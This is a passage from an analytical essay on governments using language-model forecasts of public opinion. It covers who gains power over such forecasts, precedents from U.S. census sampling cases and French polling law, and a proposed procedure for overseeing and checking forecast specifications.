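A builder gains power if its choices determine the result of the forecast and the client can't detect or replace those choices. This is most likely if few companies sell good forecasts, if they keep their methods secret, and if a law or strong custom obliges the government to act on the result. If a government must follow one supplier's forecast, that supplier's choices can decide questions on which the population is closely divided.

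The developer of the underlying language model might also gain influence, perhaps without knowing it. If five forecasting firms all use the same model, they may make the same mistake about religious voters. A client comparing the five forecasts could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The risk is realistic, given how much the results from Pew's two models differed on abortion.

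To test for this kind of power, researchers could give several builders the same question and survey data, as Nate Cohn did with five polling teams. Large differences between their predictions would show that builders have discretion. Researchers would then need to find governments that acted on one of those predictions without choosing, or perhaps even understanding, the settings behind it. Builders clearly have discretion, but no such case has come to light, so there isn't yet good evidence that their discretion has changed a law.

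The claim that power moves to builders also assumes that they want a particular verdict. A firm that sells forecasts to both parties may care much more about its reputation and next contract than about the verdict. It would then have reason to be accurate on questions that a vote will later settle and to please the client on the rest.

### When power would go to the commissioning body

An organization that orders a forecast chooses the question, pays the builder and decides whether anyone else sees the answer. If it doesn't like the result, it can hire another firm. Polling clients already have these advantages. The New Atlantis (2008) lists lobbyists, advocacy groups, government agencies and candidates among those who pay for surveys. As Verba put it, "Polls are weapons of those who can afford to mount them." He noted that rich campaigns can commission their own polls and publish only the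 helpful ones.

Cheap forecasts make it easier for a client to shop around for a favourable one. Suppose each builder's forecast on a close question is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. A client who orders one forecast has a 50 percent chance of getting the result it wants. With three forecasts, the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and with five it is about 97 percent. Real forecasts would tend to agree more often than independent ones because they share models and data, so the client might need to order more of them. Shopping around would not help much on a question where the population clearly favours one side.

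A commissioning body can also ignore every forecast it receives. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished acting for people from giving information about them. A map can describe a country accurately, but nobody authorized it to make decisions and nobody can hold it to account. A group that resembles the public represents it only by giving information about it, and so does a verdict forecast. Farrell's example is OpenAI's call for proposals for democratic processes to help decide how its AI should behave. The experiments were not binding, and he notes that they didn't cover the matters closest to the company's profits, such as who decides when to release a new model.

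To find out whether the organizations that commission forecasts benefit, researchers could compare the forecasts these organizations order with the ones they publish. If they regularly publish favourable forecasts and withhold the rest, they hold the power. Published forecasts alone wouldn't be enough to show this, because a charity that usually gets favourable forecasts may simply ask about popular policies. Nobody outside these organizations has the unpublished forecasts, so researchers can't measure how common withholding is.

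For now, power seems most likely to move to the ministers who commission forecasts of what a population would decide. No government has to obey these forecasts, several firms sell them, and clients can usually keep unwelcome results private, so a minister can probably find one that supports a decision. Builders who want to impose their own views can easily lose the contract. But organized groups would lose little power if ministers used forecasts only to defend decisions the groups had already influenced.

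### When groups would lobby over the forecast instead

Organized groups could also adapt by trying to influence the data, weights and briefings that go into a forecast if it starts to matter. In the invented country, slightly more than 1 percent of adults would have to change their minds to turn the original ban into permission. A patients' association could spend years trying to persuade them, or it could persuade one official to give the simulated public the briefing about patients, which reverses the verdict without any change in real public opinion.

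Its opponents would notice. Churches might demand a third briefing on the moral objections, and doctors might ask for weights that reflect how strongly people are affected. The groups would still mobilize, inform and bargain, but over the model's specification instead of a bill.

Something like this has already happened with polls. Bowman's *Knowing the Public Mind* describes how advocacy groups on both sides of the American stem-cell debate commissioned their own polls, one of them to show how much the wording affected the answers. Pollsters saw early on the danger of getting too close to such groups. In 1946, the American Historical Association pamphlet asked whether the public should be assured that polling organizations had no links to special interests.

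People also organize around algorithms. Farrell and Han describe the dispute over the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early discussion, then patients and donors' families joined in with different ideas about what was fair. It took them ten years to reach a formula that most of them could accept. Choosing how much a patient's age should count is similar to choosing how much group C should count, although the kidney formula didn't predict public opinion.

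This outcome would leave evidence if the process were public. Groups would submit objections to proposed weights, hire their own modellers and publish rival forecasts. Researchers could check whether specifications change after such campaigns, and whether the changes favour the groups that spent the most. They have little to study at present, because few forecasts matter enough for anyone to lobby over them.

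The kidney dispute is encouraging because patients won a place in a technical argument, but they had an unusually strong reason to take part and ten years to do it. A business association can pay a statistician to argue about weights within a week. The welfare recipients in Verba's study rarely belonged to an organization that dealt with their benefits, and lobbying over a statistical model takes more money and expertise than writing to a politician. A forecast could still include these people when nobody else does, but they would have little say over how they are counted.

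## Earlier rules for contested censuses and polls

People argued over statistical methods long before language models existed. In the United States, census counts determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, so a change in how the Census Bureau estimates how many people it missed can move a seat from one state to another. Polls have no legal force, but France has regulated them since 1977 because they may influence voters.

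### The census undercount

Every ten years, the Census Bureau sends a form to every household and then visits the ones that don't reply. It still misses some people, which is called the undercount, and it misses renters, children and some minorities more often than others. This has the same effect as giving these people a lower weight, because places where many of them live can get fewer representatives than their true population warrants.

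The Census Bureau has measured the undercount since 1940. It ran the 1990 census better than any before it, but the count was less accurate than in 1980. Congress then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and all three Academy panels recommended using a sample survey to correct the 2000 count. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999) describes the two kinds of sampling the Bureau planned.

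One sample would have replaced some of the visits to homes that had not returned the census form. The Bureau expected 67 percent of households to return it. Staff would then have visited a random sample of the rest, large enough that forms and visits together covered 90 percent of the homes in each area of about 4,000 people. If 800 of 1,000 homes replied, staff would visit 100 of the other 200, and each visited home would represent two of those 200.

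The other would have corrected the finished count:

1. The Bureau would sort the country's 7 million blocks by traits such as ethnic composition and the share of renters, and pick 25,000 at random.
2. Staff would interview the roughly 750,000 households on those blocks and compare the answers with the census.
3. The Bureau would group people who had similar chances of being counted, using region, age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and whether they rented or owned their home.
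4. It would calculate a correction factor for each group and multiply the group's original count by it.

In a simplified, made-up example, the interviews show that the census counted 95 of every 100 young renters in a state's cities. Multiplying the original count of 200,000 by a factor of 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.053, gives about 210,500.

### The 1999 ruling against sampling

Four counties, residents of 13 states and the House of Representatives sued to stop the plan. To show that it would harm them, the residents relied on Ronald Weber, a professor of government. He projected each state's population under the old and new methods, and concluded that Indiana was virtually certain to lose a seat. The government's experts criticized his figures but didn't produce a calculation with a different result.

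The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act forbids using sampling to divide House seats among the states. The Court relied on more than 200 years of census laws, starting with the one that required the 1790 census takers to swear to carry out "a just and perfect enumeration". It did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids sampling. The Act requires the government to use sampling for other population statistics wherever feasible.

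The ruling blocked the remedy that the Academy's panels had recommended for the undercount. It can be defended on the ground that Congress had set the limit beforehand and the agency doing the count could not change it. Breyer, in a separate opinion in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives*, thought the Act's wording could distinguish sampling that replaces a headcount from sampling that supplements one. On that reading, correcting a finished count is easier to justify than skipping half of the visits.

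The dispute also shows how a government can let people challenge a method before anyone knows the result. Congress had required the Bureau to publish a detailed plan, including its statistical methods, and had given anyone harmed by an unlawful method the right to sue. As a result, the two sides were already arguing in 1998 about the 2000 count.

### How imputation cost Utah a seat

The Bureau did not use sampling to apportion House seats in the 2000 census, but its count still had gaps. Even after mailing forms and visiting several times, it didn't know whether some addresses were homes or offices, whether anyone lived there, or how many people did. It filled each gap by copying information from the nearest home of the same type that had also not returned its form by mail. Statisticians call this hot-deck imputation, where "hot" means that the copied information comes from the current census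 rather than an older one.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Evans* (2002), imputation added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4 percent of the population. It raised North Carolina's count by 0.4 percent and Utah's by 0.2 percent. North Carolina gained a House seat that Utah would have won if the Census Bureau had entered zeros instead of imputing.

In an earlier lawsuit about the same census, Utah argued that the Bureau should count the state's Mormon missionaries overseas because it counted federal employees posted abroad (UPI 2002). The federal courts rejected that argument. In its second lawsuit, Utah argued that imputation was a form of sampling.

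The Court disagreed, using an example from the government. A librarian samples if she counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten, but she isn't sampling if she counts every book and then estimates how many borrowed books belong in an empty space she finds.

| | Sampling of households that didn't reply (rejected in 1999) | Imputation (allowed in 2002) |
|---|---|---|
| When the Bureau turns to it | Plans it from the start | After forms and visits have failed |
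| Homes it uses for the estimate | A random sample | The nearest similar home |
| Immediate aim | To estimate the whole non-responding population | To fill individual gaps |
| Share it estimates | About 10 percent of homes in an area | 0.4 percent of the national population |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the 1999 ruling, thought imputation was a form of sampling because it uses information about part of a population to draw conclusions about all of it. Dwyer, in a law review note on *Utah v. Evans*, calls imputation "Sampling in Disguise". The majority acknowledged that the two might differ only in degree.

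The Court's other reasons are more persuasive than its definition. Entering zero for an address where somebody probably lives is also an estimate, and usually a worse one. The Bureau couldn't easily have rigged the result, because nobody knew in advance which states imputation would favour. UPI reported that the ruling was expected to help Democrats slightly, and that George W. Bush's Republican administration had nevertheless defended the method.

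The U.S. Supreme Court approved the Census Bureau's use of estimates only for a case in which the Bureau had tried to reach every household, the estimates involved a tiny share of the population, and the alternative was much less accurate. A forecast of what a population would decide meets none of these conditions if it relies only on simulated people when interviews are possible. It estimates every opinion, and its builder uses it without first trying to ask people.

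A builder can also see the result of every combination in a specification grid before choosing one. Justice O'Connor worried that the Census Bureau might do something similar across censuses, using imputation in one and dropping it in a later one because of the results. The Court replied that it could deal with that if it happened.

The census rules work partly because outsiders can repeat the arithmetic. Weber used the same data as the Bureau's own error estimates. If a forecast's builder published the predictions for each group, a group could similarly show how the forecast's weights affected it. But if the training data are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a different choice of text would have changed those predictions.

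North Carolina had also argued that Utah sued too late. The Court rejected this, partly because a state might not learn how a method will affect it until the count is over. People affected by a forecast would have the same difficulty, but these rulings don't give them a right to sue, because the rulings concern an official count with legal consequences.

### What French pollsters have to disclose

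France had no rules on polls before 1977, and some firms with unscientific methods passed themselves off as polling institutes. Stéphane Hoynck, secretary-general of the French polling commission, gave this account under oath to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France*, 2025). Parliament set up the polling commission to check published polls connected with elections.

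The commission has nine members. Under *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (Commission des sondages, 1977), which parliament amended in 2016, the country's highest administrative, judicial and audit courts each elect two members. The president and the heads of the two chambers of parliament each appoint one polling expert. Members serve a single six-year term and may not take money from pollsters or the media in the three years before or after it.

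The law requires disclosure at three levels:

- **Readers** learn who conducted the poll, who ordered it, how many people took part and when, the full wording of the questions, and the margins of error.
- **A public notice**, which the pollster files before publication, adds how it selected respondents, how many of them skipped each question, any reward they received and the criteria for adjusting the raw results.
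- **The commission** also receives the documents behind the poll.

Anyone who breaks these rules risks a fine of €75,000, and the commission can order a newspaper or broadcaster to publish a correction.

In its survey *Le regard des Français sur leurs maires et sur les élections municipales* (2025), Cluster17 discloses that it adjusted its 1,354 responses to match official population figures and the results of the 2022 presidential and 2024 European elections. Hoynck told the inquiry that public notices generally name such criteria without explaining the method in detail. Pollsters send the commission a fuller table that includes the weights, so it can trace how raw answers became published figures.

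Antoine Léaument, the left-wing deputy who served as the inquiry's rapporteur, cited a poll by the firm Ifop whose adjustment the public can't work out. In the poll, 14.7 percent of respondents recalled voting for Jean-Luc Mélenchon in the first round in 2022, when he had won 21.9 percent. Ifop's adjustment raised that share to 21.5 percent, but it raised the share who wanted Mélenchon to run again only from 15.2 to 16 percent. The notice didn't explain how Ifop got from 15.2 to 16.

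These adjustments can be large. Hoynck recalled that in telephone polls after the 2002 election, as few as 5 to 7 percent of respondents admitted voting for Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had won nearly 17 percent. To correct for this alone, a pollster would have to count each of those respondents about 2.4 to 3.4 times.

Some pollsters publish everything they send to the commission, while others want to keep their methods from competitors. Pollsters can't cite trade secrecy to withhold their methods from the commission itself. Two experts help the commission check every poll, usually within 24 to 48 hours. There were 618 polls in 2017 and 514 in 2022.

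The commission also restricts some choices instead of only asking pollsters to disclose them. Pollsters used to adjust the results of different candidates in different ways, which left room for favouritism. They must now apply the same criteria to every candidate and keep those criteria when they repeat a poll during an election. In the invented country, a rule like this would forbid the builder from using equal weights in March and likely-voter weights in June. That switch would raise predicted support from 49.0 to 51.4 percent and turn the ban into permission without anyone changing their mind.

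### Whether French law covers simulated respondents

France's original polling law didn't define a poll, so the Commission des sondages had to work out its own definition in its first report. Since 2016, the law has defined a poll as a statistical survey that measures a population's opinions or behaviour by questioning a sample. A study that questions only a language model doesn't seem to meet this definition. A company that published such a study on an election topic would risk a €75,000 fine if it called the study a *sondage*, but might not have to file anything if it called it a forecast.

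An exception in the law may close part of this gap, because it treats vote simulations based on election polls as polls. A model trained on such polls might therefore count. But the exception doesn't mention AI, and it isn't clear that it would cover a general language model whose training text happened to contain published polls. A ministerial answer that the Assemblée nationale published before the 2016 amendment excluded vote simulations with internet panels unless the participants were a representative sample.

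The commission has interpreted its powers broadly. Until March 2025, it checked polls about a referendum only if the government had announced that referendum. It then extended its checks to polls on what people want from referendums even when none is planned. A government might order a verdict forecast in a similar situation.

If the law did apply, much of the required information would be easy to supply but would mean something different.

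| What a French pollster discloses | What the same item would reveal about a simulated public |
|---|---|
| Who ordered the poll | Who ordered the forecast, which is equally useful |
| Full wording of the questions | The wording, but not any briefing or other instructions to the model |
| Number of people questioned | Very little, since a builder can simulate as many people as it likes |
| Margin of error | Chance variation between runs, but not the model's own errors |
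| Share of people who skipped each question | How often the model gave no answer, which may be much less often than real people |
| Adjustment criteria | The traits used for weighting, but not who is missing from the population table |

Secret training data are a harder problem. A traditional pollster can hand over its raw answers, but a forecasting company that rents a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic has its own prompts and the model's answers, not the text the developer trained the model on. The law places its duties on the organization that carried out the poll, so the commission wouldn't get the training data even if the forecasting company cooperated fully.

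The law also covers only polls that somebody publishes, so the commission wouldn't see any forecasts that a minister kept private.

Even for published election polls, the checks have gaps. Seat projections, which convert predicted votes into seats in parliament, add another modelling step between what people said and the result that readers remember. Léaument said at a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale that, according to the commission's internal documents, it doesn't check these projections.

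*Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l'encadrement de l'usage* (Léaument, Panot and colleagues, April 2026) proposed stricter rules. Pollsters would have to hand over anonymous raw data and adjustment formulas within 48 hours of publishing a poll, and the commission would have another 48 hours to publish them. The bill would also extend the law from election topics to political ones, because its sponsors object that no independent body checks other opinion polls. The sponsors have an interest in the matter, since they belong to Mélenchon's party and complain that polls underestimated him by 5 points in 2022, but the bill would require the same disclosure from every pollster. It doesn't mention simulated respondents and still defines a poll as a survey that questions people.

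### Voluntary rules

In the United States, pollsters rely more on voluntary rules. AAPOR's rule against calling AI-generated data a "poll" resembles the French protection of the word *sondage*, and it could prevent confusion like that in the Axios and Aaru case. But it doesn't require a company to disclose its weights or training data, and a professional association can't fine a company that never joined it.

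Individual pollsters also make their own promises. Deane writes that Pew Research Center will describe any meaningful use of AI in a study's methodology, such as sorting people's written answers into categories. She also promises that people will choose the topics and questions, which she considers among the most consequential decisions Pew makes. A disclosure covering only the model and its weights would omit the choice of topics and questions.

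Concern for their reputation can give firms a reason to keep such promises. Jean Gaeremynck, who chairs the French commission, told the inquiry that economic and commercial research makes up 90 to 95 percent of the work of French polling firms. Political polls are a small part of the business, but they advertise the firms, so a public mistake in one can be costly. A company that sells forecasts privately to governments has less to fear from mistakes, because outsiders rarely see its work and may never learn whether it was wrong.

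## A procedure for overseeing the choices

Census law and French polling law each control part of how officials or pollsters produce a contested number, but neither covers a forecast that a minister orders privately. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose broader rules for governments that use simulated people. Under these rules, the people a simulation represents would help design it, the official record would name whoever made each choice, the client would not control the testing, and anyone affected could contest the result.

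These rules don't stop a model builder from trying specifications until one gives the answer the client wants, or settle what to do when defensible specifications give different answers. The procedure below adds steps for both problems. Several are inferences from how censuses, polls and simulations have gone wrong, and no government has tried the whole procedure.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
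| 1. Sort the choices into empirical and political ones | Inference, though Grossi also wants such choices made explicit |
| 2. Give the political ones to an accountable body before anyone knows a result | Partly Luo and colleagues, who want affected people involved before anyone builds the model |
| 3. Register and freeze the specification | Inference from the census rules |
| 4. Have independent teams build rival models | Inference from Nate Cohn's exercise with five polling teams |
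| 5. Publish the specification grid | Inference from multiverse analysis |
| 6. Give an auditor access to data and code | Luo and colleagues for independent testing, French polling law for access |
| 7. Let people see and contest how the model represents them | Luo and colleagues |
| 8. Hold real votes on randomly chosen questions | Inference |
| 9. Send disputed or close questions to a real vote | Inference |

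### Separating facts from political choices

The overseers class a choice as technical if interviews, records or a later vote could show which option is right, and as political otherwise. This stops a builder from presenting a political choice as a technical one, and it takes little more than a few days of experts' time. The sorting can fail when one setting combines both kinds of choice. For example, a "turnout model" may predict who would vote and also give everyone else less weight. An outsider would expose the failure by changing a supposedly technical setting and finding that the verdict flipped, even though no evidence could favour either version.

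Grossi finds the same difficulty in online debates. Everyone agrees that a platform should include all its participants, but there are several ways to define "inclusion" mathematically and no single right one. He argues that stating the definition openly is the only way to build confidence in the platform.

A legislature or a mini-public then decides who has standing, what weights they get, which options and voting rule to use, and whether to brief the simulated people. It does this before anyone runs the model, so nobody can pick the rules by looking at the results. Luo and colleagues warn that a simulation can make political questions look technical and move authority to modelling teams and their clients. This step is meant to prevent that.

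Voters can remove legislators but not the members of a mini-public. However, a legislature's majority may have a stake in the question, while the members of a mini-public have no seats to defend. A good mini-public also takes months and a lot of money. A reasonable compromise is for a mini-public to recommend the choices and the legislature to vote on them in public.

Even without a forecast, members can often guess which rules would help their side. In the invented country, opponents of the reproductive technology might know that group C dislikes it and ask for weights based on how strongly people are affected. The legislature could make this harder by fixing the rules for all health questions for five years, although a general rule will suit some questions badly. If it instead writes new weights for each question and those weights keep favouring the same party, the step has failed.

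Luo and colleagues advise builders who can't properly test predictions about a marginalized group to limit the simulation to other groups and state this prominently. That is sensible for many simulations, but in a verdict forecast it takes away the group's standing. Leaving out group C would raise support in the invented country from 49.0 to 52.5 percent, enough to permit the technology. It would be better to interview the group, or not to make the forecast.

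### Freezing the specification and checking it

Before running the forecast, the builder registers the exact language model, instructions, data, weights and voting rule with an outside body. This prevents the builder from running 18 versions and reporting one as if it were the only one. The body should also record each order for a forecast, so that a client can't hide unwelcome results.

Once the specification is frozen, the builder can correct real mistakes only through a public amendment, and a company may withdraw a commercial language model before anyone can repeat the run. Freezing also fails if the builder experiments privately before registering. Outsiders might notice this if they try similar specifications and find that the registered one is unusually favourable to the client.

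Rival teams then answer the same question using the same political choices, so that the result doesn't depend on one builder's guesses. This multiplies the cost. An independent body should pay the teams, because a ministry could stop hiring teams whose results it dislikes. Teams may also agree for the wrong reason if they all rent the same language model, so at least one team should use a different model and another should interview people. Testing the teams on questions with known answers would reveal this problem, because their errors would go in the same direction.

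Publishing the specification grid stops a government from presenting one version as the only possible answer. The grid should include options that the legislature rejected. If an outsider adds a reasonable option and the verdict changes, the grid was incomplete.

Openness also carries a less obvious risk. Luo and colleagues point out that a government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants to design better services or to plan more effective deportations. It is therefore safer to publish the totals and the predictions for each group, and to let only the auditor use the working model.

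The auditor checks that the builder ran the registered specification, and also tests the predictions against human answers. One possible test is the Collective Intelligence Project's Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, which eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes. The model receives a group's demographics and some of its earlier answers, then predicts the distribution of the group's answers to a new question. The test can reveal when a model gets the average right but misses dissenters.

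No agreed standard defines when a model is representative enough, so the accountable body should set a maximum error beforehand. Auditing also requires skilled staff and secure access to trade secrets, and even then auditors may be unable to obtain the training text. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic will approve bad forecasts, and this will become apparent when approved forecasts miss real votes by more than their stated error.

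### A published rule for choosing arguments

A briefing is easy to freeze when it has two versions, but harder when it draws on thousands of submitted arguments. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose a public rule for choosing which of them each participant in a deliberative poll sees. They set seven criteria:

- The same inputs always produce the same list.
- An argument's score depends only on that argument and the ones it links to directly.
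- The author's identity doesn't affect the score.
- The program doesn't read the arguments when it selects them.
- Anyone can reconstruct an old list from saved records.
- Every score breaks down into parts that people can check and dispute.
- Each participant controls the settings.

A ranking algorithm that learns from users' behaviour fails several of these tests. Syed and colleagues argue that a binding vote shouldn't depend on a selection that nobody can check, just as it shouldn't depend on an accurate count that nobody can audit. They don't claim that such algorithms rank badly.

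A simple version of their rule is:

score = *E* + *αS* + *βR*

*E* is the number of voters who have endorsed the argument. *S* is the total number of endorsements for the arguments it supports, and *R* is the total for the arguments it rebuts. The participant chooses *α* and *β*.

Their example is a city's vote on extending night buses. The table lists the three most relevant arguments in favour, none of which supports another argument.

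| Argument for night buses | *E* | *R* | Score if *β* = 0.5 | Score if *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | 0 | 46.0 | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | 9 | 35.5 | 40 |
| The city already has the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | 39 | 31.5 | 51 |

If there is room for two arguments, a voter with *β* at 0.5 sees the ones about shift workers and crashes. A voter who wants more replies to popular objections can raise *β* to 1, which replaces the argument about crashes with the one about cost.

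Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated votes, usually with 1,000 voters and up to 20 arguments on each side. They measured coverage, the share of the debate's reasons that appeared on a voter's lists. The rule reached 80.6 percent, and a benchmark that used information about each argument's subject reached 83.7 percent. Keeping the rule checkable therefore lowered coverage by about 3 points.

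But in a separate comparison, choosing arguments at random did almost as well as the rule. When a quarter of the voters coordinated to flood the debate with repetitive arguments, random selection covered 44 percent of the reasons and the rule covered 37 percent. The rule still covered more reasons early in its list. During the same attack, its first five arguments covered 32 percent of the reasons, while the first five random ones covered 19 percent. The rule also had better total coverage when many submissions gave no real reason.

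The full rule gives a link between arguments more weight when more people support it. Without this weighting, coverage under the attack fell to about 22 percent.

These results only cover what voters would see, since the simulated voters never changed their minds and no humans took part. The rule also gives no points to a new argument that nobody has endorsed and that isn't linked to anything popular, so an argument about a side effect known only to one patients' association could start at the bottom.

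A verdict forecast could use such a rule instead of a briefing written by the builder, but real people would still have to submit and endorse the arguments. Simulated citizens can't choose their own settings, so the accountable body would have to choose *α* and *β* for them.

### Contesting a forecast and accepting a loss

Luo and colleagues want the people a forecast represents to receive three things before it informs a decision: the results in plain language, an explanation of what the model can't capture, and a formal way to object. These steps make it harder for a builder to misrepresent a group unnoticed. They also take time and staff, and showing people their own digital twins means storing sensitive predictions about them.

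Organized groups may file most of the objections, while people who never hear about the forecast remain misrepresented. Overseers should check the objections against interviews with a random sample of the population. If accepted corrections keep moving the forecast in a direction the interviews don't support, lobbying has distorted the process.

Another question is whether people accept a result when they lose, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 181 people in the United States, who voted on three proposals about work: setting a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and giving strong priority to domestic job applicants.

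The experiment varied whether participants had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and views, and whether they saw a display of other people's opinions. About half did each. The display placed each interviewed person by the support a language model had predicted from their interview. Viewers had to open three profiles, with low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings. Those who had been interviewed could also see their own position and click "Disagree with prediction?" to correct it. The predictions were 82 percent accurate on average.

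Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. To make this believable, the researchers chose which profiles to display. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw mostly profiles of people who opposed it, and opponents saw mostly profiles of supporters.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group reached it by 0.77. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary, and both effects are large by that measure. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this estimate was less certain. The display had no clear effect on what people thought of the policies.

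The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving an increase of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The comparison is imperfect because interviewed participants had agreed to return a week later, while the others were new recruits.

The results support letting people see who disagrees with them and why. But the display also increased trust in outcomes the researchers had staged, so a builder could use a similar display to make a slanted forecast more acceptable. Overseers shouldn't treat public trust as evidence that a forecast is correct.

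### Checking forecasts with real votes

A builder can be careful on questions that will go to a vote and careless or dishonest on the rest. Holding votes on randomly chosen questions makes this riskier for the builder. Suppose a government orders 40 forecasts a year and, after the builder has frozen all the specifications, officials draw four of the questions by lot for a referendum. If the builder slanted ten of the 40 forecasts, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of those ten questions will go to a vote.

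National votes are expensive, and citizens may resent turning out for questions picked by lottery. Four results a year would expose large errors but not a consistent slant of 2 points. A referendum counts only those who turn out, so the builder must register a separate prediction of the vote itself. Otherwise, it could blame any error on the difference between voters and the whole population. The check has failed if the government keeps cancelling votes after the draw, or if the builder does much better on questions it could tell were likely to be drawn.

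The last step, which applies to every forecast, is to hold a real vote on the question if defensible specifications predict different outcomes, or if any of their totals differs from the winning threshold by less than the model's usual error.

The invented forecast meets both conditions. Eight of its 18 specifications lead to permitting the technology and ten lead to banning it. If the model's error were 12 points, the same as the average for Pew's digital twins, any total between 38 and 62 percent would be too close to call, and all 18 totals fall in that range.

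Other specifications still matter even if the legislature has already settled the political choices and has a preferred specification. With equal weights and no briefing, the two data sources would still lead to different predictions. Weighting people by how strongly they are affected would remove that difference, but then the choice of weights would have helped decide whether the technology is legal. A legislature that wants to make that decision should vote on the technology itself, where voters can see what it is doing.

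A referendum isn't neutral either, because it counts only the people who turn out. With the invented turnout figures, voters would probably approve the technology regardless of which data source is right about group C. But the law would have set the voting rule beforehand, and people in group C could change the result by voting in larger numbers.

Requiring a vote when a forecast is close would make forecasts much less appealing to governments, because they would have to hold votes on the questions they most wanted to avoid asking. To avoid those votes, they might drop specifications that gave awkward results or understate the model's error. Overseers should be suspicious if many published totals fall just outside the margin that would trigger a vote.

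### A personal delegate for every citizen

Augmented democracy, which Gudiño-Rosero studies, would give each citizen an AI agent instead of predicting everyone's preferences with one model. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines these agents voting on every legislative proposal. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and take over at any time. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a more limited version, a public platform where an agent interviews its user, takes part in discussions while the user is away, and produces results that the user can inspect and correct.

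| | Verdict forecast | Personal delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes a person's views | The model builder | The person, through instructions and corrections |
| How much each person counts | Whatever the specification sets | Usually one vote each |
| Who chooses the questions | The commissioning body | Whoever controls the agenda |
| What happens to people who take no part | The model predicts their answers | They abstain, or a default setting votes for them |

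Personal delegates have an advantage in consent because a citizen can correct a wrong prediction before it counts. But most people may never check. Suppose 70 percent of adults in the invented country leave their delegates on the default settings. If the company that supplies the delegates changes the defaults in a way that raises this group's support by 2 percentage points, total support rises by 1.4 points, from 49.0 to 50.4 percent, and the technology becomes legal.

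Owners may also mislead their delegates. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people strategically reveal their preferences to an AI representative. For example, if a group sets a budget by averaging its members' figures, someone who wants a slightly larger budget gains by asking for an enormous one. A majority vote between two options avoids this problem, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

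Privacy is a harder problem, because a delegate needs a detailed account of its owner's politics, while a secret ballot leaves no record of how someone voted. Lavi replies that militaries and banks protect sensitive data, and that people now care less about political privacy. This isn't very reassuring for someone whose employer or government would punish them for their views. Gudiño-Rosero warns that digital twins of individual politicians could help others manipulate them, and advises against building twins of citizens.

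*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for AI that helps citizens express their own views and understand other people's over AI that speaks for them. That avoids false representation, but it doesn't solve the problem delegates are meant to solve, which is that few people have time to consider every law.

### Who chooses the people who make the choices?

The procedure relies on an accountable body to choose the specification, but somebody has to choose that body. If the legislature does it, the existing electorate has already decided who counts, and if a mini-public does it, someone has to decide who can enter the lottery. This is Baum's circularity again, and adding another committee wouldn't remove it, because someone would have to choose that committee too.

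Every democratic decision starts from institutions that earlier people set up, so overseers don't need a perfectly neutral starting point if voters can see the choice, challenge it and replace the people who made it. Overseers can also test how much the starting point matters. If a legislature, a mini-public of citizens and a mini-public of all residents would choose different specifications but get the same verdict, who chooses matters little in practice.

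This reply is weaker when the current electorate excludes the people whose right to be counted is in dispute. A legislature elected only by citizens may have little reason to count foreign residents. The procedure can reveal their exclusion but can't force the legislature to end it. At a minimum, a government shouldn't use a forecast to decide who will choose future specifications, because a forecast that counts the wrong people could lead it to pick people who would keep that error.

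A related objection is that the people the overseers are meant to control may end up controlling them. A government can appoint friendly auditors, builders can offer them jobs, and organized groups can lobby them. Lavi considers power the most serious worry about personal delegates for a similar reason, which is that setting up the system requires people with central power who would then have to give it up. Her only answer is that the system is still worth developing because there is some chance they will.

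A better defence is to prevent any single group from controlling every check. The legislature can choose the weights while an independent office pays the rival teams. Fixed terms and limits on later employment, like those in French polling law, can protect the auditors. Random votes are the hardest check to corrupt, because thousands of people count the ballots and the losing side has a reason to watch.

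These protections cost money and slow decisions, and they can still fail. Warning signs would include auditors who never reject a forecast, rival teams that lose their contracts after disagreeing with the government, and overseers who often go on to work for the models' builders. Ordinary regulators have the same problem, but it would be harder to spot here because a slant of 1 or 2 points is enough to change the predicted result on a close question.

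### Advisory and binding forecasts

A government could treat a forecast as advice or promise to obey it. If the forecast were binding, ministers couldn't ignore unwelcome results, as they can with private polls, and decisions would be quick. But the model builder's mistakes would have the force of law, and nobody would have voted for the decision.

The researchers who build these systems mostly oppose going that far. Gudiño-Rosero's system never lets simulated lawmakers cast votes on their own, and it ties each position they state to the real lawmaker's voting record. He also wants anyone who uses such a system to label its outputs as simulations and report their uncertainty. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated the participants in a real public deliberation about two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, using survey data from that deliberation.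 It concludes that the results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

A forecast can do harm even when it is labeled advisory. Luo and colleagues warn that even a simulation that everyone considers provisional can gain authority once it enters the official record, because later models may treat it as a baseline. eWEEK describes a risk that agencies will rely on simulated consultation because it is cheap and convenient, and gradually stop asking real people.

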